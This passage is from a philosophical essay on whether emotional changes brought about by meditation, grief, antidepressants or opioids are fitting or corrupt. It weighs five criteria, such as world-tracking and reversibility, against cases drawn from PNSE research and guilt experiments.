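The modern philosopher Mark Siderits, who defends much of this, fills in the steps in *Buddhism as Philosophy* (2007). The argument, with the point about possessions added, is roughly as follows.

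1. A person consists of those five kinds of thing and nothing else.
2. Nothing of those kinds lasts through a whole life.
3. A self would have to last through a whole life.
4. So there is no self.
5. If there is no self, nothing can be its lasting possession.
6. Craving and much suffering present events as gains or losses for a lasting self.
7. So craving and much suffering misrepresent their objects.

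This is the right kind of argument to show that a reaction is unfitting, because it doesn't rely on suffering being unpleasant or harmful. Critics can attack its early premises by saying that a self might exist that nobody can observe, although Siderits would ask what reason we have to believe in it. They can also say that a person might be a living animal that lasts for eighty years while its parts change. Buddhists can accept this second point, because in their view "person" is a convenient label for a connected series of events, as "chariot" is a label for wheels, an axle and a frame.

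Premise 6 is harder to defend. Siderits is thinking mainly of the despair of someone who had assumed that his life had a meaning for a self at the centre of it, and who then realises that he will die. The premise is plausible for that kind of suffering. But a toddler with an earache is suffering too, and it's hard to believe that she mistakenly thinks she has a permanent self.

### What craving gets wrong

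Kaj Sotala, whose essays explain meditation in terms of psychology, offers a version of premise 6 that doesn't attribute a theory of the self to anyone. In his account, the mind registers a sensation as pleasant or unpleasant, and craving then adds the feeling that one can't be all right unless the pleasant thing stays or the unpleasant thing stops. Suffering comes from the gap between how things are and how they supposedly have to be. People can also act without craving. For example, someone may step out of a cold shower because staying in is unhealthy, without feeling that the cold is intolerable.

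If craving a promotion involves feeling that you can't be all right without it, we can check whether that feeling is accurate. In 1998, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues reported that assistant professors expected to be unhappy for years if they were denied tenure, but that people who had been denied it were not reliably less happy than those who had received it. A lecturer who feels that her life will be unbearable without tenure is therefore probably mistaken, and if she stops craving it because she sees this, the change passes the test. Sotala's account seems the strongest form of the argument from error, because the error it describes is common and doesn't depend on any metaphysics.

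However, it corrects only her belief that she can't be happy without tenure. She may still be right that tenure is worth having and that the refusal was a real loss. Sotala accepts that someone can acknowledge that the world is quite bad and still have lasting happiness. He argues that happiness doesn't *need* to depend on external conditions, since the mind generates it. A sceptic can agree and still ask whether happiness *should* depend on them. Even if the mind can produce a feeling in any circumstances, the feeling may not fit all of them, as the electrode example shows.

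Sotala also warns that reduced craving can leave mistakes uncorrected. A person with little craving might notice that he is irrationally angry and probably ruining somebody's life, but think "why not" and do nothing about it. His calm about his anger would then fit the facts no better than the anger does.

Steven Byrnes thinks most people are mistaken to credit their actions and feelings to an inner self, which he calls the "Active Self". He argues that nothing in the brain corresponds to it and that people in PNSE stop using the idea, so he considers their view of the self more accurate than the ordinary one. But some of them also describe an infinite, invisible source of life, which he does not believe exists.

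If Byrnes is right, people who lose the Active Self stop being anxious about their anxiety. This change seems fitting, because being anxious is not usually dangerous. But Byrnes also expects some of a man's worry about a friend's health to fade as a side effect, since people who dwell less on their anxiety are less often reminded of its cause. Nothing the man has learned about his own mind shows that his friend is well, so this further calm fails the fourth step.

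### The death of a child

The *Therīgāthā*, a collection of verses by early Buddhist nuns, includes the story of Ubbirī, who weeps at a cremation ground for her daughter Jīvā. A voice, which tradition identifies as the Buddha's, tells her that mourners have cremated 84,000 daughters called Jīvā there, and asks which of them she is mourning. She replies that he has pulled the arrow of grief from her heart.

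The question might correct a mistake. If Ubbirī was distressed partly because she felt that fate had singled her out, 84,000 other funerals are good evidence that it hadn't. But she might also have answered that she was mourning the child she had brought up, whose death is no less of a loss because others have died.

Whether the absence of a lasting self makes her distress unfitting depends on what she takes to be true in feeling it. If she sees Jīvā as a permanent possession that somebody has taken away, her distress is mistaken, as is any parent's assumption that a child is hers to keep. But most of a parent's distress seems to be about plainer facts: a particular girl was alive and enjoyed things, and she might have had another seventy years but now won't. Losing those years is a great loss even though they would have ended.

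A Buddhist could reply that without a self, nobody has lost those years, but this reply would undermine compassion as well. Śāntideva, an eighth-century Indian monk, argues in the *Bodhicaryāvatāra* that suffering has no owner, and concludes that people should prevent all of it, no matter whose it seems to be. If pain is bad without an owner, the loss of seventy years of happiness can presumably be bad without one too. In that case, the argument gives a mother no reason to grieve less for her daughter, though it may give her a reason to care more about other people's children.

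Derek Parfit reached a similar view of the self without relying on Buddhism. He wrote in *Reasons and Persons* that he had once felt imprisoned in a glass tunnel, moving faster every year towards darkness, and that the walls disappeared when he stopped believing that personal identity was a deep further fact. He then cared less about his own death and more about other people. This is roughly the change we should expect if a false belief about the self had been distorting his concern. The change doesn't support indifference to a child's death, since the child is one of those other people.

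The argument also applies to pleasant reactions. If distress at a daughter's death presupposes a lasting self, so does delight at her wedding, and someone who corrected the error should lose both or keep both. Many of Martin's participants reported instead that positive emotion grew as negative emotion declined. That pattern needs some explanation besides the correction itself, though it doesn't prove corruption, since misery may depend on the error more often than joy does.

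### Recovering too quickly

In *Love and Death* (2007), the philosopher Dan Moller discusses evidence that many people recover from the death of a spouse much faster than people expect. George Bonanno and colleagues followed 205 older people from before their spouse's death until eighteen months after it. Nearly half had low levels of depression throughout. Psychologists usually treat this resilience as good news. Moller thinks we also have reason to regret it, because it suggests we matter less to the people who love us than we had thought, and because it stops us from seeing how much we have lost.

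Moller compares ordinary people with imaginary ones who are even more resilient and would hardly be troubled by a death. Most readers find that prospect disturbing, and a sceptic will say that it closely resembles awakening. But his argument also weakens the sceptic's position. If quick recovery blinds people to a loss, ordinary widows and widowers are already partly blind to theirs, so their reactions are not a reliable standard for judging a meditator's.

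One could reply that people with little depression can still feel a loss. Bonanno found that most of the resilient people had pangs of grief or intense yearning in the early months. A widower might sleep well, enjoy his lunch and miss his wife every day, and missing her may be how he registers that she mattered. If so, the question for a meditator is whether he misses anyone, which a questionnaire about depression or anxiety would not reveal.

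Berislav Marušić raises a related puzzle in *Do Reasons Expire?* (2018), which he wrote about the death of his mother. Her death was his reason to grieve. After a while he grieved much less, and this seemed all right, but she was still dead and had mattered just as much. If the reason hasn't changed, it's hard to see how both the grief and its fading can be fitting. Grief lessens with time, but the passing of time doesn't seem to be a fact about his mother that would justify feeling less. Marušić thinks the puzzle remains. A mourner can see his grief as a response to the person who died or as a process of healing with a normal course, but he can't easily combine the two views.

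Oded Na'aman has proposed that some emotions are fitting as processes, so that earlier stages can make later ones fitting. On this view, a widow's calm after six years is correct partly because she has grieved, much as it is reasonable to leave a concert after hearing it but odd to leave before it begins. This would distinguish her from a meditator who was calm on the day of the funeral. Another possible reply is that a death makes grief fitting without requiring anyone to feel it all the time. Nobody makes a mistake by not laughing at every funny joke, and if the same goes for grief, a meditator who feels none hasn't necessarily misjudged anything. But someone who finds no joke funny does seem to be missing something.

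### Anger that achieves nothing

Amia Srinivasan argues in *The Aptness of Anger* (2018) that anger can be fitting even when it makes things worse. People often tell victims of injustice to calm down because anger will alienate possible allies. This may be sound advice, but it doesn't show that the victims have nothing to be angry about. She thinks anger is apt when there has been a real moral violation, the person is angry because of it, and the anger is in proportion to it. She also thinks such anger is a way of appreciating injustice, somewhat as a person can appreciate a painting's beauty instead of merely knowing that it is beautiful. She adds that victims who have to choose between apt anger and their own interests suffer a further injustice.

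Śāntideva's chapter on patience contains both kinds of argument against anger. He warns that a moment of anger can destroy the merit of a thousand ages, which is a reason to avoid anger but not evidence that it is mistaken. He also points out that people don't get angry with bile for making them ill, because causes make it act as it does. Human beings also act from causes, so he sees no reason to be angry with them either. This second argument is about fit, since it denies that the offender has the feature that would make anger fitting.

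Srinivasan's side can answer that, unlike bile, a landlord who cheats his tenants can understand that he is hurting someone. A cause explains why he cheated them without making the cheating fair. Śāntideva's argument would also rule out gratitude, because a generous neighbour acts from causes too.

Martha Nussbaum objects that anger includes a wish for the offender to suffer, and that his suffering would not undo the offence. She is right that payback doesn't restore a stolen deposit. Srinivasan replies that angry people need not want the offender to suffer, and may want him to recognise what he did. If so, the tenants' anger can be entirely accurate, and a meditator who no longer gets angry needs another way to notice that someone has been wronged. The drivers at Martin's earlier locations may still have had one, since they swore at whoever had cut them off, then got over it within 90 seconds.

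### Eight experiments on guilt

Andrew Hafenbrack, Matthew LaPalme and Isabelle Solal tested what happens when people with something to feel guilty about meditate on their breathing. *Mindfulness meditation reduces guilt and prosocial reparation* (2021) reports eight experiments with more than 1,400 people in total. The participants included American adults recruited online, Wharton undergraduates and graduate students in Portugal, and they listened to eight-minute recordings, according to the University of Washington's *Mindfulness meditation can reduce guilt, leading to unintended negative social consequences* (2022).

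In the first experiment, people wrote about either something that had made them feel guilty or the previous day. They then listened to a recording that told them either to focus on their breathing or to let their minds wander. Foster School of Business' *Got Guilt?* reports that the people who meditated felt less guilty than the others, whichever subject they had written about.

In a later experiment, everyone wrote about a time they had wronged someone and then divided a hypothetical $100 between a birthday present for that person, a charity for African flood victims, and themselves. Those who had meditated gave about 17 percent less to the person they had wronged than those who hadn't. In further experiments, reduced guilt statistically accounted for the effect, and in one of them, meditation made people's wish to make amends depend less on whether they had done wrong.

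This relief fails the fourth step. Watching one's breath for eight minutes provides no information about whether one was to blame, so a person who had betrayed a friend could get the same relief as someone who had survived a crash. But the results don't show that the meditators ended up with too little guilt. Some may have begun with too much, or may have apologised years ago, and the researchers did not assess how much guilt each memory merited. Giving less to an old friend's birthday present and more to flood victims might also be a good use of $100. An experiment could test whether the relief depends at all on how much guilt people deserve by asking some to recall a harm they caused on purpose and others a harm that was plainly not their fault, then comparing how far their guilt fell.

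In the last experiment, some people listened to a loving-kindness meditation, in which they pictured others and wished them happiness and freedom from suffering. They were more willing to contact, apologise to and make up with the person they had harmed than people who had focused on their breathing. Greater attention to others and stronger feelings of love accounted for the difference. INSEAD Knowledge's *Meditating away a guilty conscience* explains that breathing meditation reduces negative emotion, whereas loving-kindness meditation adds positive emotion.

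So the people who practised loving-kindness may have had a new motive for apologising without any stronger sense of having done wrong. A friend who receives the apology might not mind, but someone who apologises only out of warmth might be just as eager to console a friend he hadn't hurt. He would then feel the same towards a friend he has betrayed as towards one who is having a bad week.

Generalising from these recordings to a whole contemplative tradition would be unfair. Hafenbrack told PsyPost (*Mindfulness meditation reduces prosocial reparative behaviors*, 2022) that many secular versions of mindfulness have toned down or removed the philosophy that encouraged people to treat others well. The experiments also measured immediate reactions to a short exercise, mostly through what people said they would do. The evidence on lasting differences between people is only indirect. *When it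 really counts* reports two studies in which more mindful people were no more likely to help others when helping required a personal sacrifice. A larger meta-analysis had found a positive link, but it relied mostly on people's own reports of how helpful they were.

### Whether feeling certain is evidence

Martin's participants in PNSE often had a powerful sense of being in touch with a deeper reality, and many were unwilling to have it questioned. But they were certain of different things, which is a problem for anyone in PNSE who says he doesn't need this reasoning because he can directly see how things are. At Location 3, Christians felt a constant union with God, and others felt a consciousness that pervaded everything, including inert matter. Those who moved on to Location 4 lost these feelings, and losing them made them *more* certain that they were experiencing the truth.

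People at Location 3 perceive God or a universal consciousness pervading everything, and people at Location 4 don't. Both groups feel completely certain, but if both take their experience as a report about the world, one of them is wrong. Neither group can tell from its feeling of insight whether it is the mistaken one.

One well-known Buddhist teacher was at Location 2 when Martin told him about a man at Location 4 who had no emotions and no sense of agency. The teacher insisted that the man was stuck in a jhana, and was sure enough to enter that jhana himself so that Martin could interview him and compare the answers. He had spent years examining his own mind with great skill, but it took other people's reports to make him less certain. He got to know the man, and one of his own advanced students moved to the same location. The teacher then accepted that he might have been wrong, and eventually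 experienced Location 4 himself.

A sense of insight can even arrive with almost no content. The nineteenth-century doctor Oliver Wendell Holmes once inhaled ether and felt that he had grasped the key to the universe. He wrote it down, and when he recovered he found that it was about a strong smell of turpentine. People also have this feeling when they solve a problem. A mathematician who suddenly sees how a proof works is often right, but she still checks the proof, and her hunches are worth taking seriously because of her record of checked proofs. Nobody has a comparable record for hunches about whether everything is okay.

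The participants' points of agreement might be better evidence. People at all four locations reported a change in the sense of self and a feeling that life was fundamentally okay. Agreement among people of different religions and of no religion is some evidence that the feeling is accurate, if they arrived at it independently. But the same kind of brain change could have produced the feeling in all of them, whether or not it is accurate.

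The philosopher Chris Letheby considers a similar worry in *Philosophy of Psychedelics* (2021). Patients who take psilocybin in a clinical trial, sometimes while dying of cancer, often feel much less afraid after an experience of cosmic unity. Critics ask whether the treatment just gives them a comforting delusion if there is no cosmic mind. Letheby believes there probably isn't one, but still thinks the objection mostly fails. In his view, the benefit comes mainly from loosening the brain's model of the self, and many patients improve without adopting any supernatural belief. They can also learn something true from the experience, namely that their ordinary sense of self can change and that they can attend to the world in other ways.

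His reply works well for a depressed man who was convinced he would always be a failure. That conviction was false, and the drug shows him that his view of himself can change. The reply works less well for fear of death. A woman with cancer may learn that her sense of self is a model which can dissolve for an afternoon and come back, but this doesn't show that dying at forty with small children is no loss. If she is calmer afterwards because she dwells less on herself, the treatment may be a great mercy and she may have no false beliefs, but her calm may still be no more fitting than her fear was.

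It is also somewhat unclear how often false or unsupported beliefs are involved. In a 2021 survey study that Letheby worked on, Christopher Timmermann and colleagues found that people who attended psychedelic ceremonies tended to move away from materialist views, and that larger shifts were associated with larger improvements in mental health. The correlation doesn't show that the beliefs caused the improvement, since people who feel better may become more open to the idea of a benevolent universe.

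### If there are no correct reactions

For the woman at the red light, checking whether a reaction fits is nearly the same as checking a fact. But D'Arms argues that even danger is not a purely factual matter. Parents could agree on the exact probability that heading a football will give a child concussion and still disagree about whether heading is dangerous. In his view, they disagree about whether a risk of that size merits fear. A rational alien without emotions would adjust its behaviour smoothly to each probability and see no point in calling some risks "dangers" and others not.

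Who could be wrong about a death depends on where the standard for correct reactions comes from. If the badness of a death is independent of human responses, nearly everyone could be wrong about it, including both mourners and contemplatives. If a death instead merits whatever normal people feel about it in standard conditions, contemplatives who don't grieve are wrong by definition, because most people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes fitting-attitude theories as a middle way, on which values depend on human sensibilities but even normal people can react wrongly. Joy or grief could then be correct for creatures like us without being correct for every rational being.

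Its example is a species of lone but rational wolves, who would have no reason to want one another's friendship. If fitting reactions depend on what sort of creature someone is, a practice that changes a person deeply enough might change which reactions fit. A contemplative could claim that grief was correct for the man he used to be but isn't for him now. But unlike the wolves, he still has a wife and friends, and his wife might reasonably answer that her death ought to matter to someone who has been married to her for thirty years.

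A thorough sceptic about value would say that no reaction is ever correct, which would leave the criterion with nothing to test. D'Arms thinks few people could live by such scepticism, because they go on feeling ashamed and afraid and have to decide what to make of those feelings. Even a sceptic could keep part of the test, since many emotions depend on ordinary beliefs that can be checked without a theory of value. For example, a father who hears that his son's plane has crashed may be distraught until he learns that the boy missed the flight, and he can then see that he was grieving over something that hadn't happened.

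## What happens when the criteria disagree

An opioid high passes the reversibility test, while a widow's recovery from grief fails it, though few people would call her recovery corrupt. Applying all five criteria to the same set of cases shows how often they disagree. Two of the cases, antidepressants and opioids, need some explanation first.

### An accountant on Prozac

The psychiatrist Peter Kramer coined the phrase "cosmetic psychopharmacology" in 1990 for using drugs to improve the personality of someone who isn't ill. Kramer (2009), in *Incidental Enhancement*, recalls depressed patients who, on a new antidepressant, became livelier, more optimistic and more decisive than they had been before their illness. One architect taking Prozac recovered from an episode of paranoia and found himself "better than well", with a sharper memory and fewer obsessions.

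Recovery from the illness itself is the easier case. Suppose a depressed woman feels nothing when her daughter gets into university, and wrongly believes her colleagues despise her. If a drug lets her enjoy the news and drop the belief, her reactions fit the facts better than before.

The bioethicist Carl Elliott worries about a different patient, an accountant in Illinois who looks at his lawnmower and his suburban house one day and wonders whether this is all there is. Bolt (2007), in *True to Oneself?*, retells the example, which asks whether a psychiatrist should give him Prozac. Elliott (2002), in *Happiness and Sadness*, used a puzzle from the novelist Walker Percy to raise the same worry with the US President's Council on Bioethics. Two men in New Jersey have rewarding jobs and good relationships, but one feels at home in his life and the other feels alienated from his. A psychiatrist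 with a depression questionnaire would say the first man is better off. Percy was less sure, because some situations call for alienation, guilt or shame.

Psychiatrists consider how well a patient gets on at work and with family, as well as the patient's mood. Elliott replied that some jobs are demeaning and some families are dysfunctional, so doing well in them proves little. This is a good reason not to treat competence as sufficient evidence that a change is legitimate.

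Elliott's worry about the accountant assumes that alienation fits the man's life and that the drug would remove it. Kramer questioned the first assumption at the session where Elliott spoke. He suggested that low mood may once have kept hunter-gatherers in their caves when food was scarce, but that it could mislead someone who has to be at work by nine and has less painful ways of judging his prospects. Kramer doesn't put much faith in evolutionary explanations, and this one doesn't quite answer Elliott's objection, since the accountant isn't worried about food. But nobody has shown that the accountant's life is empty, and many sensible people are happy having a house and a lawnmower.

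*Enhancement Technologies and the Modern Self* (Elliott, 2011) gives an example that is easier to judge. Some people take stimulants to get through long days of boring computer tasks, when the larger problem is the job. Their boredom is an accurate response to the work, which would be just as dull if a drug made it feel fascinating.

Whether antidepressants remove alienation is an empirical question, and Elliott told the council that it was open. He said some research suggested that the drugs cause emotional blunting, apathy and a loss of shame in at least some patients, which matched what his friends and colleagues told him, but he didn't estimate how many. *Cognitive Enhancement and Liberatory Possibilities of Antidepressant Therapy* (Jakubowski 2008) cites patients of Kramer's who became more empathetic and sensitive. Both effects could occur, in different patients. Depression itself can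 also dull people's feelings, so its effects are easy to blame on the drug. A fair comparison would include how strongly a patient reacted to good and bad events before she fell ill, while she was ill but not yet on the drug, and after she started it.

Jakubowski also argues that no pill can cure existential alienation, because it comes from the human condition and not from a chemical imbalance. Prozac won't make the accountant immortal or give his life a purpose, but it might stop him from minding, as Elliott fears.

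Kramer imagines a treatment that should satisfy them both. It would protect nerve cells from stress damage but otherwise leave a person's temperament alone, so the accountant could still wonder about his lawnmower. Someone who suffered a humiliating loss could still feel anxiety, alienation and despair, but the stress response would subside instead of getting stuck. This would improve world-tracking, because despair that persists whatever happens has stopped responding to the facts.

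### Whose change is it?

Critics also say that these drugs turn the patient into someone else. DeGrazia (2005), in *Enhancement Technologies and Human Identity*, answers that this objection confuses two meanings of "identity". Numerical identity is being the same individual over time, while narrative identity is a person's sense of who they are, including their values and life story.

1. The drug alters the patient's identity.
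2. Altering someone's identity is highly problematic.
3. So the drug is highly problematic.

The first premise is true only of narrative identity, because the accountant on Prozac is still the same man and remembers buying the lawnmower. The second is safe to assume only about numerical identity, because if he lost that he would cease to exist. If both premises are about narrative identity, the second is open to DeGrazia's question of what is wrong with changing it if the person autonomously consents.

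Bolt sets out DeGrazia's conditions for autonomy. A person must act on a preference and identify with it, and that identification must not result mainly from influences they would reject on careful reflection. A woman who wants surgery to look like a Barbie doll might fail the last condition if sexist norms have shaped her wish without her noticing.

Bolt thinks DeGrazia underestimates the importance of narrative identity. Her example is a man whose obsessive-compulsive disorder had resisted treatment for twenty-two years before he received deep brain stimulation. Doctors took a year to find the right settings, and some of the settings they tried made him tireless and impulsive or intensely happy. His friends and family no longer recognised him as the person they knew, and he lost some friends. So a change in narrative identity can bring serious losses, but the lost friendships don't show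 whether his new reactions were mistaken.

DeGrazia's conditions are a careful version of prior endorsement, so he and Elliott need not disagree about the accountant. The decision to take Prozac could be entirely the man's own and still leave him more content than his life merits. Elliott conceded to the council that nobody has a right to obstruct an uncoerced choice. Charles Krauthammer, a council member and former psychiatrist, felt much the same about individuals, but he thought it would have been catastrophic if Americans had taken a pill to remove their grief after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

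Patients often defend the change by saying they feel like themselves at last. Elliott notes that people say the same about cosmetic surgery, and even about having a healthy limb amputated. The American footballer Ricky Williams, whose social anxiety had led him to give interviews with his helmet on, said the antidepressant Paxil let him act like "the real Ricky Williams". He was also a spokesman for its manufacturer. Elliott takes such remarks as expressions of a moral ideal, that people should be true to themselves, and not as literal descriptions of what a drug does. The remarks show that the patient approves of the change, but this is later endorsement and therefore weak evidence that the change is legitimate.

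### A fire and a dose of morphine

Suppose the man who felt contented about the fire in his flat was in hospital, on morphine after an operation. The morphine also makes his wound hurt less, and the two effects deserve different verdicts. The surgeon has already closed the wound and the nurses are watching it, so he would learn nothing useful from more pain. His contentment about the fire is different, because he has lost his home and feels as though he hadn't.

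A nurse could end his contentment within minutes by giving him naloxone, a drug that blocks opioids. He would then feel both the wound and the loss of the flat. He is unlikely to ask for naloxone, but that hardly matters after a single dose of an opioid, which will soon wear off. If he took opioids every day for a year, he might want to stop and find that he couldn't, and his case would then fail the test of reversibility as well.

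### The cases side by side

The table uses the examples of a single dose of morphine and the depressed woman, not the accountant. "Missing" means that nobody has the relevant evidence or the example doesn't supply it. "Disputed" means that people could agree on the evidence and still disagree about the verdict.

| Case | World-tracking | Competence | Reversibility | Prior endorsement | Fittingness |
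|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain patient with an electrode and dial | Fail: pleasure follows the current | Fail: she neglects herself and can't stop | Fail: she can't leave the dial alone | Missing: she wanted pain relief, but perhaps not this | Fail: nothing merits the pleasure |
| Opioid high | Fail: good and bad news feel alike | Fail for some hours: he is too drowsy to ring his insurer | Pass: it wears off | Pass: he agreed to the dose | Fail: a fire doesn't merit contentment |
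| Recovery on an antidepressant | Pass if good news pleases her again; missing on how often the drug blunts | Pass: she can concentrate again | Pass: she can come off it gradually, though she may relapse | Pass: she wanted to recover | Pass for baseless despair; disputed for alienation |
| Fading grief | Pass: a new loss would still hurt | Pass: she can plan again | Fail: she can't bring the anguish back | Often fail: the newly bereaved may dread caring less | Disputed, though most people accept it |
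| Daniel, who taught himself to love jazz | Pass: he prefers some records to others | Pass: he has lost nothing | Partial: he could stop at any concert, but can't choose to be bored again | Pass: he chose the method | Pass if the music is good |
| Elsa, whose cult made her love jazz | Missing: she might love a vacuum cleaner as much | Missing: the cult may have harmed her judgement | Fail: the cult controlled the process | Fail: she would have refused the drugs | Pass if the music is good |
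| Mood raised by 10 points throughout | Pass: every gap stays the same | Missing: nobody has tried it | Missing: it depends on the method | Missing: it depends on the person | Fail: bereavement feels mildly good |
| Pain met with equanimity | Missing: the main experiments used one painful level | Likely pass, unless warnings come late | Pass within a session; missing after decades of practice | Pass: they chose to train | Pass for a harmless shock |
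| PNSE with abilities intact | Partial: bad events still disturb the peace | Pass, though self-knowledge may suffer | Fail: no known way back | Missing: nobody recorded it beforehand | Disputed: it depends on what losses merit |
| PNSE at Location 4 | Probably fail: only traces of emotion | Mixed: demanding jobs, forgotten appointments | Fail: no known way back | Missing: nobody recorded it beforehand | Disputed: a death may produce almost no feeling |

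The two verdicts on world-tracking in PNSE are based on what participants told Martin. At Location 1, the death of a close relative could suppress inner peace for several days. At Location 3, the death of a child could still reduce it for a time. Some participants left situations that kept disturbing their peace, including a few who divorced. Leaving a bad marriage may show that a person still registers what is wrong with it, or only that they want to protect their peace.

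Much less seems to happen at Location 4. Martin interviewed one heterosexual man on a university campus on a warm day, when women were sunbathing on the lawns. The man said his eyes occasionally turned towards one of them, but nothing further arose. Others at this location described frustration, or fragments of negative emotion that never fully formed. These traces are why the entry in the table is "probably fail".

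### A counterexample for each criterion

Four of the five criteria are neither necessary nor sufficient for a legitimate change.

| Criterion | Legitimate change that fails it | Corruption that passes it |
|---|---|---|
| World-tracking | A man stops tensing up at foreign accents | A raised mood makes bereavement mildly pleasant |
| Competence | A new mother loves her baby and forgets her appointments | An electrode delights a capable man with his own bankruptcy |
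| Reversibility | A widow's grief fades | An opioid makes a man contented about a fire |
| Prior endorsement | A widow's grief fades, though she had dreaded it | A Parkinson's patient chooses mania so that he can walk |
| Fittingness | None | None |

Fittingness has no counterexamples because it is so close to the definition of corruption.

Passing the other four criteria together (world-tracking, competence, reversibility and prior endorsement) isn't sufficient either. A woman might have a stimulator that raises all her feelings by 10 points. She chose it a year ago with full information, and her memory and judgement are excellent. She can turn it down whenever she likes, and she sometimes switches it off for a week to check that she still can. Her brother dies while it is on, and she finds the news very slightly pleasant. She passes all four criteria, yet her reaction is wrong if his death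 merits any sorrow at all.

### When one fault causes several failures

Counting failed criteria can exaggerate how bad a change is, because the criteria are not independent. Choosing to return to an earlier way of evaluating requires competence, because a person has to remember what it was like, compare it with the present and stick to a decision. The woman with the dial failed on both competence and reversibility because of a single fault, her compulsion.

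Suppose such a compulsion is four times as likely if someone's evaluations are corrupt as if they are sound. An onlooker who starts from even odds and learns of the compulsion should think corruption 80 percent likely. If he treats the two failures as separate evidence, he counts the compulsion twice, reaches odds of 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1, and thinks corruption 94 percent likely.

Informed approval also depends on accurate information. The retired doctor didn't know how badly he was sleeping, so any approval he gave to PNSE was based on incomplete knowledge of his own condition. Prior endorsement has the same weakness if a teacher tells beginners about the peace but leaves out the forgotten appointments.

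Judging fit also depends partly on world-tracking. People often notice that a reaction is out of proportion by comparing it with others. A man who is as upset about a parking ticket as he was about his divorce can tell that one of the reactions is wrong. If he felt equally calm about both, he could still reason that a divorce matters more, or ask his sister, but he would lack the evidence that feelings normally provide. So when someone at Location 4 reports that calm is the right response to a death, it matters whether they feel any differently about a death than about a parking ticket.

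### Three ways to combine the verdicts

The strictest rule accepts a change only if it meets every criterion. It rejects the electrode, the opioid high and the adjustable stimulator. It also rejects the widow's recovery because she can't undo it, and it would reject learning to read for the same reason. Because fittingness is one of the criteria, the rule never accepts a real corruption if people judge fit correctly, but it rejects many good changes. It would count PNSE as corruption because nobody knows how to leave it, even if every feeling in it were accurate.

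Weighting the criteria avoids this, but the weights are hard to choose. If each pass scores one point, the woman with the adjustable stimulator scores 4 out of 5. The widow passes on world-tracking and competence, and on fittingness if her calm is appropriate by now, so she scores at most 3. Equal weights therefore rank the first woman's mild pleasure at her brother's death above the widow's ordinary recovery from grief.

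Giving fittingness more weight corrects the ranking. If it counts for w points, the stimulator still scores 4 and the widow scores 2 + w, so she ranks higher if w is more than 2. With w at 3, she scores 5 out of a possible 7 and the stimulator scores 4. But the more fittingness counts, the less certain the total is in cases where people dispute fittingness. If PNSE with abilities intact gets full marks for world-tracking and competence and none for reversibility, it has 2 points. Prior endorsement could add up to 1 point and fittingness up to 3, so the total could be anything from 2 to 6.

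A better rule uses the criteria for different purposes. World-tracking, competence, reversibility and prior endorsement are checks for damage. A change that fails any of them needs an explanation but may still be legitimate. The new reactions must also be fitting. The widow's recovery fails two of the checks, but both failures have a good explanation, and most people would accept that her calm is fitting. The adjustable stimulator case passes every check but fails on fittingness, because nothing justifies the user's pleasure at her brother's death.

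This rule works poorly for moods that aren't about anything. Kramer's architect became sharper and less obsessive, and perhaps also more cheerful on ordinary days. An ordinary day doesn't merit any particular level of cheerfulness, so fittingness can't justify the new level, and the rule would wrongly reject a harmless improvement. The rule therefore needs an exception for such moods, which should only have to pass the checks for damage as long as they don't distort reactions that are about something. The exception wouldn't cover the architect if he were also cheerful about a colleague's cancer.

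The rule can also go wrong if the person who has changed is the only judge of fit. The cult accountant would say that delight is the proper response to giving his savings away. Other people have to help judge fit, and they may be mistaken too. The rule doesn't settle the case of PNSE, but it does show which evidence would help.

### A study of awakening

Martin interviewed people who were already in PNSE, so he couldn't compare them with their earlier selves. In a later phase of his research, a four-month programme produced PNSE in some participants, which meant researchers could examine volunteers before anything changed.

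Researchers might recruit 300 people and randomly assign half to the programme and half to an equally long and sociable course, such as choral singing. Some in the first group would never reach PNSE, and those who did might have been unusually calm to begin with. The researchers should therefore compare the two whole groups, as well as each person's results before and after. They would also have to warn volunteers about the known harms of meditation and withdraw anyone who got into difficulty.

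Before starting, each volunteer would record what they expected and what they would regard as damage. One might write that she would happily forget a few appointments but would be horrified to stop missing her dead mother. The researchers would keep these statements sealed so nobody could revise them afterwards. This would fill the "missing" cells for prior endorsement.

Two people who knew each volunteer well would describe the volunteer's sleep, temper, tension and kindness every few months. The researchers would check the descriptions of sleep against data from a wristband. To tell lost ability from lost interest, they would set tasks at unusual times, such as telephoning at 3.40 on a Thursday, and pay the volunteer or a charity for each success.

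To measure world-tracking, researchers would ask volunteers to rate their mood several times a day and note what had just happened. Other people, who couldn't see the mood ratings, would score each event from −3 (very bad) to +3 (very good). Suppose a woman's mood used to rise by one point for every step up this scale. If it now rises by half a point, her reactions are weaker but still follow events, whereas if it hardly rises at all, her reactions no longer follow events. The researchers should calculate this rate separately for bad events, because someone could stop responding to bad news but still respond to good news.

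The most useful comparison would be between volunteers' distress over real troubles, such as a lump that needs treatment, and their distress over false alarms, such as a scan that came back clear. If awakening corrects mistakes, it should reduce distress over false alarms more. A fall in distress from 6 to 1 for false alarms but only from 6 to 4 for real troubles would count against corruption. A fall from 6 to 1 for both would count in favour of corruption, especially if people also put off seeing the doctor.

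Corruption would be even more likely if volunteers couldn't remember appointments even when paid to, if their partners saw stress that the volunteers denied, or if the volunteers ended up in the condition they had earlier described as damage. It would be less likely if their abilities held up, their partners agreed with their accounts, and serious events still moved them more than trivial ones. Forgotten appointments should count for less than the other evidence, because they bear on competence and only indirectly on whether a feeling is merited.

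A contemplative could object that real troubles also involve craving, so awakening should produce an equal fall. The objection has some force for grief but much less for a lump, since a person who feels no concern about a lump and ignores it has plainly missed something. Over several years, some of the volunteers would lose a parent. Their friends could report whether they missed the parent, talked about them and looked after the rest of the family, and the researchers could compare these reports with what each volunteer had written in advance.

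The researchers should also interview in full anyone who left PNSE, which Martin did not do with the 17 people who had lost it. Asking whether life was better before or after would mostly reveal which state they were in when they answered. Asking what they had failed to notice during PNSE would be more useful. If a man said he had been too calm to see how frightened his son was during an illness, the researchers could ask the son.
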